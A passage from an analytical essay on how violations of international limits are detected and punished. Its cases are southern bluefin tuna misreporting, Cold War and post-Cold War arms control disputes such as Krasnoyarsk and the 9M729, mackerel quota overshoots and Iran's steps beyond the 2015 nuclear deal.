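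An excess of this kind, like Norland's 45 tonnes, could pass as measurement error for years. In 2006 Australia kept its full quota while Japan lost half of its own. That difference is defensible given the evidence on each side, but the farm review had not shown that Australia was within its limit.

### How false reports corrupted the quota

Fisheries scientists estimate the size of a tuna stock partly from how much fleets have caught and how their catch rates changed as a result. Suppose a fleet reports catching 5,000 tonnes in a year, and its catch per hook falls by a tenth. If we ignore births and natural deaths, the fleet caught a tenth of the stock, so the stock had been 50,000 tonnes. If the fleet actually caught 10,000 tonnes, the same fall in the catch rate implies a stock of 100,000 tonnes.

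Unreported catch can make a stock look smaller than it is. When the commission's scientists added the unreported catch to their model in 2006, their central estimates of the adult stock rose from 50,000 tonnes to between 110,000 and 170,000, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries. The estimates of the original, unfished stock had also changed, and the adults still came to only 10 to 13 percent of it, so the higher figures didn't justify more fishing. In all the scenarios, taking more than 14,925 tonnes a year would probably reduce the stock further.

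The catch rates were suspect as well. A ship that sets 3,000 hooks, catches ten southern bluefin and logs five has halved its apparent catch rate. If every ship always logged half its catch, scientists would underestimate the catch rate but still get its trend right. If the proportion logged changed over time, they might miss a real decline or see a false one. The Japanese catch rate was the main index of abundance, and the commission had just adopted a formula that relied on it to set future quotas.

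To correct the index, scientists needed to know what share of the missing fish came from fishing trips that were already in the data. They thought 25 to 75 percent was the most realistic range. At 100 percent, true catch rates would have been as high as in the 1970s, which didn't fit most other evidence about the stock. The observer records suggest that the share may have been low, but the high-seas observer programme ran only from 1991 to 1994. In 2006 the scientists ran a set of scenarios instead of making a formal assessment.

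The damage may extend beyond southern bluefin. At least 27 percent of Japan's longliners fished for the species each year, and most of them caught other tuna for the rest of the year. If captains logged southern bluefin as bigeye or yellowfin, they also distorted the records that scientists use to assess those stocks around the world. A later paper, *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck 2012), calls for minimum verification standards and changes to the burden of proof in fisheries science. Under the existing practice, official catch figures were accepted as true unless somebody could prove better ones, and the members who could have supplied that proof had the least reason to do so.

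### What Japan and the commission did

In October 2006 the commission cut Japan's quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for five years from 2007. Japan accepted the cut, although the members had never agreed on who caught the fish. Japan could accept a smaller quota because of the excess catch it admitted for 2005, while still rejecting the review.

The cut was a mild punishment. It reduced Japan's quota by about 15,300 tonnes over the five years, less than a tenth of the estimated excess. Even if Japanese ships took only half of the excess, they kept the profit on about five-sixths of that half. This penalty alone, coming fifteen years late, would not have deterred a government that expected it.

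Japan's new domestic rules, in force from 1 April 2006, did more to raise the chance of being caught. According to CCSBT, they initially gave 142 ships individual quotas, so a captain could no longer gain fishing time by under-reporting his catch against a shared total. Crews had to tag every southern bluefin with a serial number and the ship's call sign. They could land the fish at only eight ports, where government inspectors checked every landing. Knowingly buying or processing illegal fish also became a crime.

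Together these rules make illegally caught tuna harder to sell. A captain can still catch it, but has to get it past an inspector and find a buyer willing to risk prosecution. The maximum fine was only 500,000 yen, the price of about 250 kg of tuna at the time, or roughly three adult fish. The heavier penalties were up to two years in prison and, for serious offences, the loss of all southern bluefin quota for five years.

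The commission also agreed to develop a catch documentation scheme, make satellite tracking of ships compulsory, and put observers on all vessels that collect tuna from fishing boats at sea. Under the scheme, forms accompany the fish from capture to export and import. Each year, the commission's secretariat compares the forms with each other and with the members' reported catches, a comparison that had taken Australia years to arrange. An electronic version is due to replace the paper forms on 1 April 2027.

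### The fishery since then

The stock has recovered well, like the related bluefin of the eastern Atlantic. CCSBT's 2026 assessment puts the stock's reproductive capacity at 28 percent of its original level (range 21 to 37 percent), up from 23 percent in 2023. The stock is now about the size that gives the highest sustainable catch. The commission had aimed for an even chance of exceeding 30 percent by 2035. After its 2026 meeting, it reported that it now expects to reach that target by 2028. It has raised the annual catch limit from 20,647 tonnes to 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029.

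The recovery is also indirect evidence that the unreported catch shrank. The members' limit for 2007 was 11,530 tonnes. Another 11,000 unreported tonnes a year would have taken the total well above the 14,925 tonnes that scientists thought the stock could sustain. The evidence isn't fully independent, since the assessment still uses catches and catch rates that ships report.

The documentation scheme now reveals much smaller problems. In its compliance review, CCSBT (2025) found every member's reported catch below its limit in the latest complete season. Indonesia had exceeded its limit by 457 tonnes over 2019 and 2020 and was taking the excess off its limits for 2022 to 2026. The commission had granted it a temporary extra 130 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026, subject to annual review, which offsets most of that reduction. About a fifth of Indonesia's export forms for 2024 also listed more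 fish leaving the country than the original catch forms recorded.

South Africa's catch documents for 2024 implied 46 percent more tuna than the country had reported. But the secretariat had estimated the whole weight of processed fish by multiplying their processed weight by 1.8, and South African measurements of 6,216 fish gave a factor of 1.28. Using 1.28 instead reduced the gap to 8 percent, or less than 20 tonnes.

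The scheme is weakest in importing countries, which are supposed to send the secretariat copies of the documents that arrive with the fish. In 2024 four members did not fully do so, the worst result for any of the scheme's requirements that the secretariat checked. Without these copies, it is harder to compare a fleet's reported catch with what buyers received, the kind of comparison that revealed the earlier excess.

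Some fishing is outside the scheme. *CCSBT non-member catch* (2023) estimates that ships from countries outside the commission caught 500 to 1,500 tonnes between 2018 and 2020. It uses a statistical model because there is no reliable direct information on what these ships catch.

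## Arms control: when the accused state denies the violation

Japan never accepted the findings about its fleet, but it let an independent panel examine its fish markets. A government accused of breaking an arms treaty rarely allows a similar independent review. The evidence against it usually comes from satellites, intercepted signals or informants, and the accuser keeps much of it secret to protect its sources. The accused state offers an innocent explanation, and no court decides which account is right. Members of some treaties can take a dispute to the UN Security Council, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto a resolution.

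In January 1961, governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mostly about how to detect secret tests. In a Foreign Affairs article that month, "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that this left out half the problem, because a state that expects detection may still cheat if it can escape the penalty. Two years later, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026).

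Iklé had developed the idea in a study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). As Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which let the injured state catch up, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than before. A threat to catch up is a poor deterrent. Suppose a hidden weapon is worth 10 to a state, and its rival has a 90 percent chance of finding it. If the rival responds by building the same weapon, the violator gains nothing when it is caught and 10 when it isn't, for an average gain of 1. Better monitoring shrinks that gain but never turns it into a loss. To deter the violation, discovery has to leave the violator more than about 1.1 worse off than if it had complied.

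Iklé doubted that governments would go that far. Punishing a violator means spending more on defence and risking an arms race, and the injured government often has other policies that it would rather not endanger. He also thought the public would need evidence that looked authoritative and impartial, and that it would soon forget. (He later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so he had a chance to find out.)

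### Complaints in private: the Standing Consultative Commission

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, and an interim agreement limited the launchers for those missiles. The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle complaints, and it met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Each side sent a commissioner and a team of advisers, and neither could outvote the other.

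The commission's proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed otherwise. Its mandate covered both violations and "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could raise a concern without accusing the other side of cheating. Two American commissioners, Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, described the work in a closed hearing that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had kept the United States from making a complaint. He thought secrecy even helped, because Soviet officials who didn't know what the Americans could see would be more careful. He also favoured some vagueness in the rules, because the Soviet Union could use a precise definition of a forbidden test to design one that fell just outside it.

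One dispute the commission settled concerned the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing air-defence radars against long-range missiles, since a network of such radars could become part of a secret missile defence. In 1973 American intelligence picked up signals like those of the SA-5's radar during Soviet missile tests. By early 1975 analysts were reasonably confident that the radar was tracking the missiles, and in February the United States raised the matter in the commission. The Soviets replied that they were only using the radar for measurements at a test range, which the treaty allowed. But the signals stopped within weeks, and in late April the United States said it considered the matter closed.

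Detection therefore took up to two years, and the response took less than a month. The Soviet Union never admitted a violation. A Pentagon paper in *SALT Compliance*, a file circulated by Connor (1976), calls the Soviet explanation questionable at best, because the Soviet Union had other radars for taking measurements. The private setting let Soviet officials stop without confessing. The two governments later agreed on what "testing in ABM mode" meant. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) mentions this agreement as one of several that clarified grey areas.

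The United States was also slow to satisfy complaints. From 1973 its crews put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over missile silos during construction work. The Soviet Union objected that the shelters hid the silos from its satellites. The United States said the shelters were only there to keep off the weather, which seems to have been true, but it did not shrink them until 1977 or stop using them until May 1979.

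The commission could do little when no rule existed. American negotiators had wanted to define a "heavy" missile, but the Soviet side had refused. The United States then announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union ignored when it deployed the SS-19, a missile about 50 percent larger by volume than its predecessor. The deployment broke no rule, but it removed much of the effect the Americans had expected from the limit.

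### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, because a large radar deep inside the country might help guide interceptors in a nationwide defence. Such radars take years to build, longer than any other part of the system, so the rule was meant to give each side early notice if the other was preparing to break out of the treaty.

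In July 1983 an American satellite found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, facing north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Work had gone on for several years before the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, even though the building was to be thirty storeys high. The location left no doubt that the Soviet Union was building the radar. The Soviet government said it would track objects in space.

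By then the Reagan administration was making little use of the private commission, as Everard describes in *Arms Control Discourse*. It took its case to Congress and the public instead. In January 1984 it reported that the Soviet Union had "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty (White House 1984), and a year later it dropped the qualifier (White House 1985). Pike, in a newsletter for the Federation of American Scientists, saw an isolated case that the two sides could resolve by negotiation.

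Soviet officials knew that their explanation was false. In December 1986 Katayev (1986), a Communist Party arms expert, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inwards. Its real purpose was to close a gap in early-warning coverage. According to Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the defence ministry chose an inland site because it was cheaper than a lawful one on the coast, where the weather was brutal and there were no roads or railways. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the CIA had worked out the radar's purpose by June 1986, but the agency's report stayed secret until 2000. In public, American officials kept warning of a possible nationwide defence. Each government thus withheld information that would have weakened its case.

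The Soviet side also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by putting modern phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The treaty forbade new early-warning radars outside national territory. The Americans answered that both sites already had radars in 1972 and that the treaty allowed modernisation. Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, pointed out that none of the five old radars had been a phased array. His objection was reasonable, but the Krasnoyarsk radar still violated the treaty.

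In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen, scientists and journalists photograph the Krasnoyarsk site, and in October it announced a halt to construction, but it still hoped to get something in return. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a November 1987 memo by six senior officials that the National Security Archive has published in translation, proposed trading the radar for the American ones at Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Either deal would have given the Soviet Union a concession in exchange for a radar it should never have started building.

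The longer a government waits to act on a violation, the harder it is to explain why it is acting now. In July 1988, American government agencies recommended by three to two that Reagan declare a "material breach", which would have given him legal grounds for ending the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988). The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* records that opponents saw too little reason to upgrade the charge, because four years had passed since the radar's discovery and the United States had already called it a serious violation.

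Washington settled on a different penalty, declaring in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that no new strategic arms agreement was possible while the Krasnoyarsk radar existed. A few weeks later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed turning the radar into an international space research centre. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of State George Shultz replied that a working radar could easily go back to its old use. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, his advisers Nitze and Timbie wanted both antennas and the buildings under them destroyed, though the power supply might stay. Their test was whether rebuilding the radar would again take as long as the negotiators had assumed in 1972, which amounts to restoring the time the United States would have to respond.

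In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He said the leadership had needed four years to learn the facts. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. Signs of demolition appeared in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990). The response lag was more than four years to the halt in construction and almost seven to the start of demolition.

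A smaller dispute from the same talks is a closer example of erosion. The Soviet Union had moved parts of an ABM radar from a test range to Gomel, in Belarus, which the treaty forbade. Karpov described the parts as a rotating tower with an antenna, and Shevardnadze described them as a van. Shultz said Gomel wasn't important enough to deserve so much trouble, but he also explained that the treaty's negotiators had banned such moves because many minor radars could add up to a significant capability. Reagan had said in a report to Congress that no violation of a treaty is a minor matter. By 1988 the Americans had inspected Gomel but still could not get the parts removed, because they and the Soviets disagreed about whether there was anything to remove.

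### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001. After that, each government could rely only on its own intelligence.

The treaty let a state test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, over any distance. Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. Ten years later, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had disguised the missile's range by first flying it well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test would have looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

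American diplomats first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013, a detection lag of about five years. Officials had reportedly been worried since 2011, so some of the lag was due to their own caution. The United States publicly accused Russia in July 2014, but Russia carried on and had begun deploying the missile by early 2017. In December 2018 the NATO allies jointly declared Russia in violation, and the United States gave it sixty days to comply. The United States then announced its withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, more than six years after the first complaint, with Russia still in possession of the missiles.

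For most of those years, the two governments did not agree on which missile they were arguing about. The United States did not publicly give the missile's Russian name until November 2017, and Russian officials said they did not know which missile it meant. American officials replied that they had privately given Russia the coordinates of tests and the names of the companies involved. After the name became public, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said its maximum range was 480 km. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow. The Americans did not attend, which made little difference because nobody can determine a missile's range from the outside of its canister.

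Russia made three counter-charges. It said the United States had put forbidden launchers on land, because American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland used the Mk 41, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. It also said that the target missiles in American missile-defence tests were themselves intermediate-range missiles, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States answered that the sites lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks, that the treaty allowed such targets, and that drones were not missiles because they return from their flights.

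Russia's complaint about the launchers was the strongest of its three. No Russian inspector could check what software the sites had, and sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 on land. The Pentagon said the test launcher was set up differently from those in Europe. Still, the United States might have lost little by offering to show Russia the Romanian site in exchange for a real examination of the 9M729. Experts proposed such a trade at the time, but the governments never agreed on one.

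The war in Ukraine later provided some public evidence of the missile's range. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at their country 23 times since August, and that one missile had flown more than 1,200 km.

### Why the radar came down and the missile stayed

| | SA-5 radar | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed activity begins | 1973 | Around 1980 | About 2008 |
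| United States complains | February 1975 | 1983 | May 2013 |
| Accused state's explanation | Range measurements | Space tracking | Range of only 480 km |
| Outcome | Stopped within weeks | Demolition began in 1990 | Treaty ended in 2019 |

Leverage is probably the largest part of the answer. Gorbachev badly wanted a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States could refuse to conclude it until the radar was gone. This gave Washington a penalty that arms treaties usually lack, one that hurt the Soviet Union without ending the ABM Treaty. By 2014 Russia was already under sanctions for seizing Crimea, and the United States had fewer benefits left to withhold. Russia wanted to extend New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but the Trump administration showed so little interest in extending it that refusing to do so was hardly a threat.

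The missile also mattered more to Russia than the radar had to the Soviet Union. The radar was unfinished, and an enemy could have destroyed it in the first minutes of a war. Still, giving it up left a gap in coverage that Russia closed only in the 2010s, after the ABM Treaty had ended, partly with a new radar at Yeniseysk, close to the old site. The 9M729 was mobile, easy to hide and ready for use. Krepon suspects, though he admits he is speculating, that Russia's generals had always resented the INF Treaty and wanted to take back what Gorbachev had given away.

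If he is right, withdrawal could not have deterred them. It freed Russia from a limit it disliked and let it share the blame for the treaty's end, so it was no penalty at all, whereas the usual worry is that ending a treaty is too large a penalty for a small breach. The United States had also tried milder measures. In December 2017 it restricted trade with two Russian companies involved in the programme and began research, which the treaty allowed, on a land-based missile of its own. In Iklé's terms, these measures were at best restorative, and they came nine years after the tests began. Washington also had its own reasons for leaving, since China, which was not a party to the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range.

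The kind of evidence also mattered. The radar was a violation because of its location and the direction it faced, and a visitor with a camera and a compass could confirm both. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including former negotiators, said publicly that the radar was illegal, so Moscow couldn't dismiss the charge as Reagan's propaganda. The 9M729 was a violation because of how far it had flown years earlier, as recorded by sensors the United States would not describe.

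Political change in Moscow clearly helped too. Without Gorbachev, the Soviet Union might have finished the radar. But his government was still not honest about everything, including its biological weapons programme.

### Biological weapons: a treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and members who suspect a violation are supposed to consult one another. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began a major violation by building a huge secret research organisation, Biopreparat, behind a civilian front. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military laboratory, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat.

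The explanation was false, but it held up for years. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its reports, and documents in the National Security Archive show that he doubted a laboratory accident was the cause. By the time the United States formally declared a violation in 1984, it had damaged its own credibility. Reagan's officials had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using "yellow rain", a supposed toxin weapon, in Asia, but never produced convincing proof. Roberts says this persuaded many friendly governments that America could not keep its evidence straight. He adds that those governments may also have found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

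In late October 1989, within days of Shevardnadze's speech about the radar, Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. He was the first witness from inside, which puts the detection lag at about fifteen years. As Hoffman (2010) recounts in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, the British and American ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. In August Shevardnadze replied to the US secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived.

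The same foreign minister admitted one violation and denied another less than a year later, so the new politics in Moscow evidently weren't enough to produce a confession. Satellites could see the radar, and a treaty that Gorbachev wanted depended on its removal. The laboratories, however, looked like ordinary laboratories. Western leaders also kept their protests quiet, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev, so denial had few consequences.

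### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, dealt with the problem of secret evidence by letting each side inspect the other's weapons. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile at a base and count the warheads on it, so a government could check a suspicion without revealing a satellite or an informant.

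Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in non-compliance, the first such finding since the treaty began, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The next month Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas in June. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits.

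The State Department later assessed that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. It was confident that Russia had not exceeded the limit by a large number. A few extra warheads would not have changed the military balance, and inspectors might have settled the question in a few visits. Without inspections, the United States could neither prove a violation nor rule one out.

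New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had already used its single five-year extension and had no replacement ready. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty ended he called the treaty a bad deal that Russia had grossly violated, and said experts should work on a new one. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the following week that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. By then, neither country's inspectors had visited the other's missile bases for almost six years, so each would have to judge the other's restraint mainly from satellite photographs, which can show a missile silo but not how many warheads are inside.

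## Open breaches in small steps: mackerel quotas and Iran's enrichment

Two other limits failed with hardly any secrecy. Governments publish the limits they set each year on their boats' mackerel catch in the north-east Atlantic, and the total has exceeded what scientists advised every year since 2010. Iran announced most of the steps it took beyond the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, and inspectors measured the results.

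### Mackerel: an agreed total without agreed shares

Six coastal states share the mackerel stock: the European Union (which counts as one), the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia fishes for it mostly in international waters. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises on the total catch.

The dispute began when mackerel spread north-west in the late 2000s. Iceland's catch went from about 4,000 tonnes in 2006 to 112,000 in 2008, and the Faroe Islands' from 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011. Iceland and the Faroes had a fair claim to fish in their own waters, but the EU and Norway didn't want to reduce their own shares. After that, governments usually accepted the total catch that scientists advised, but rejected one another's shares of it and declared their own quotas.

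The figures up to 2025 come from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025). Those for 2026 come from *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), a summary by Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet. Where the advice was a range, the table uses the upper end.

| Year | Advised catch (thousand tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice | Spawning stock (million tonnes) |
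|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572 | 885 | 877 | 53% | 8.9 |
| 2011 | 672 | 959 | 950 | 41% | 10.5 |
| 2012 | 639 | 927 | 900 | 41% | 11.2 |
| 2013 | 542 | 906 | 937 | 73% | 12.3 |
| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 39% | 12.9 |
| 2015 | 906 | 1,229 | 1,216 | 34% | 12.0 |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% | 11.3 |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% | 9.6 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% | 8.7 |
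| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% | 7.6 |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% | 6.4 |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) | 31% | 2.7 |
| 2026 | 174 | – | about 400 (expected) | 129% | 3.2 |

Catches mostly stayed close to the declared quotas, so governments were enforcing the numbers they had announced. Strictly speaking, they weren't violating a shared quota, because no division of the catch bound them all. A government that cut its own quota by 10,000 tonnes would have borne the whole loss, while its rivals could have caught many of the fish it left in the sea. Atlantic yellowfin tuna has the same problem. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that fleets have exceeded the total limit for 12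 years and that governments again failed to agree on shares in November.

The mackerel stock seems to have collapsed at least partly because fewer young fish joined it. The number of two-year-olds fell from 27 billion in 2012 to fewer than 3 billion in 2023. The data don't support blaming overfishing alone. The stock grew until 2014 even though fleets were catching far more than scientists advised, and ICES now estimates that fishing pressure was below the sustainable maximum in every year from 2009 to 2021.

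Overfishing did more harm once the mackerel stock was weak. Fishing pressure has been above the sustainable maximum since 2022. In 2025 the spawning stock was about 330,000 tonnes short of the critical level of 3.07 million tonnes, below which it may fail to replace itself. From 2022 to 2024, fleets caught about 685,000 tonnes more than advised. Following the advice would probably have kept the stock near or above the critical level, even though some of those fish would have died anyway.

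Buyers reacted before governments did. The Marine Stewardship Council, whose label shows shoppers that a fishery is sustainable, suspended the mackerel certificates in 2019. World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting* attributes the suspension to continued overfishing and the poor state of the stock. Declared quotas still rose in each of the next two years.

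### The mackerel deals for 2026 and 2027

Norway, the Faroe Islands and the UK agreed mackerel quotas in June 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). Iceland joined them in a new deal on 15 December 2025, after ICES had cut its recommended catch by 70 percent. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives the four parties a combined 79.45 percent of the total catch and applies through 2028. But it sets the total for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes, 71 percent above what ICES recommended.

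The four governments took that number from a list of alternatives in the scientists' own document. It carried a 57 percent chance of leaving the stock below the critical level in 2027, compared with 50 percent under the advice, so it wasn't an absurd choice. The deal also lets each party exceed its quota by 10 percent and subtract the excess the following year. In an annex, the four ask ICES to work out what would happen if catches were consistently 10, 20 or 30 percent above its advice. (That is at least realistic.)

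The claims still add up to more than the total. According to World Fishing, the coastal states' quotas, including those of the EU and Greenland, come to about 107.5 percent of the total, down from almost 118 percent before the deal. Russia claimed another 22.5 percent. Together, these claims equal 130 percent of 299,010 tonnes, or about 389,000 tonnes, close to the expected catch of 400,000. A little over half of the excess above the scientific advice therefore comes from the higher total, and most of the rest comes from overlapping shares.

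The European Commission said the deal threatened the stock's long-term survival, according to *European Commission warns of ‘irreversible damage’* (2025). Europêche, an association of EU fishing companies, notes that the EU had set its own provisional limit at 90 percent of the scientific advice. That limit lasted about three months, until EU ministers eased Ireland's quota cut from 70 percent to 48 percent in March 2026. The four other parties had cut the total by the same 48 percent. Ireland's minister said he wanted to "level the playing pitch", according to RTÉ's *€32m mackerel agreement secured at EU council* (2026). In effect, the four-party total had become the baseline even for a government that had objected to it.

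Only Russia faced a penalty. In June the other members of the regional fisheries commission capped its catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred their ships from refuelling vessels that exceed the cap. The EU, the UK and Iceland also closed their ports to such vessels. *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (Perishable News, 2026), a reposted European Commission statement, attributes the overfishing "particularly" to Russia. Russia's 2026 claim was large, but the country took only 9 percent of the catch in 2024, while Norway and the UK together took more than half. Governments already imposing sanctions on Russia could punish it with little to lose, whereas punishing each other would have put other fishing agreements at risk.

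For 2027, ICES advises a catch of at most 352,938 tonnes, twice its previous advice but still about a tenth less than the boats are catching this year. The chair of a Scottish industry group says the recovery "vindicates" the higher total for 2026 (Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). This seems too generous to the governments, because Are Salthaug, the Norwegian scientist responsible for the stock, attributes the recovery partly to the halving of the catch and partly to a decent number of young fish, which they could not have counted on. Havforskningsinstituttet reports a 33 percent risk that the stock will fall below the critical level in 2028 even if the governments follow the new advice.

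### Iran's steps beyond the 2015 deal

The nuclear deal of July 2015 lifted most international sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme. Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 percent uranium-235, which suits a power station, whereas a bomb typically uses about 90 percent. It could stockpile up to 300 kg of this material, in a chemical form containing 202.8 kg of uranium, and it accepted wider inspections. Under these limits, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, giving the other parties that long to respond.

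The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran kept to them for another year, then announced that it would exceed some of them and gave the remaining parties 60 days to make up for its lost oil and banking business. When they didn't, it took further steps, at first about every two months.

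| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the stockpile limit, then enriches to about 4.5 percent |
| September 2019 | Drops the limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow, an underground site |
| January 2020 | Drops the limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 percent |
| February 2021 | Ends the wider inspections |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent |

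Iran's first step was small, with inspectors measuring 205 kg of uranium on 1 July 2019, about 1 percent over the limit. Later steps were also responses to events outside the deal. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, and Iran moved to 60 percent after sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks.

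The jump from 20 to 60 percent took much less work than reaching the 3.67 percent the deal allowed, though it looks like the largest step. Enrichment effort is measured in *separative work*. For a given amount of uranium-235, and assuming the plant leaves 0.3 percent in its waste, enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent takes about 59 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes 89 percent of that work, and reaching 60 percent takes about 97 percent. A small stock of 3.67 percent uranium is still fairly safe because it contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, but a growing stock of 60 percent uranium leaves very little time to respond.

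Iran had about 18 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in November 2021, 128 kg two years later and 441 kg in June 2025. The IAEA counts about 42 kg as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so by June 2025 Iran had enough for ten. By 2023 American officials thought Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb in about two weeks, though building a usable weapon would have taken longer.

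The breaches also became less open. Inspectors could still measure uranium at declared plants, but after February 2021 Iran withheld camera recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. So a government that announces every breach can become harder to monitor if one of them restricts inspections.

### The return of sanctions and two wars

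The deal had one formal penalty, *snapback*. Any participant could report serious non-performance to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. But snapback would restore all the sanctions at once and would probably end the deal.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, so inspectors couldn't establish how much of the 441 kg of enriched uranium had survived or where it was. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August, offering to delay it if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks. The sanctions returned a month later. The snapback option would have expired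 on 18 October, which probably explains the timing better than any particular breach does.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. By then, inspectors had not measured Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium for more than eight months. Because of the bombing, anyone who wants to restore a limit on the stockpile must first verify what is left of it.

### Who broke the nuclear deal first

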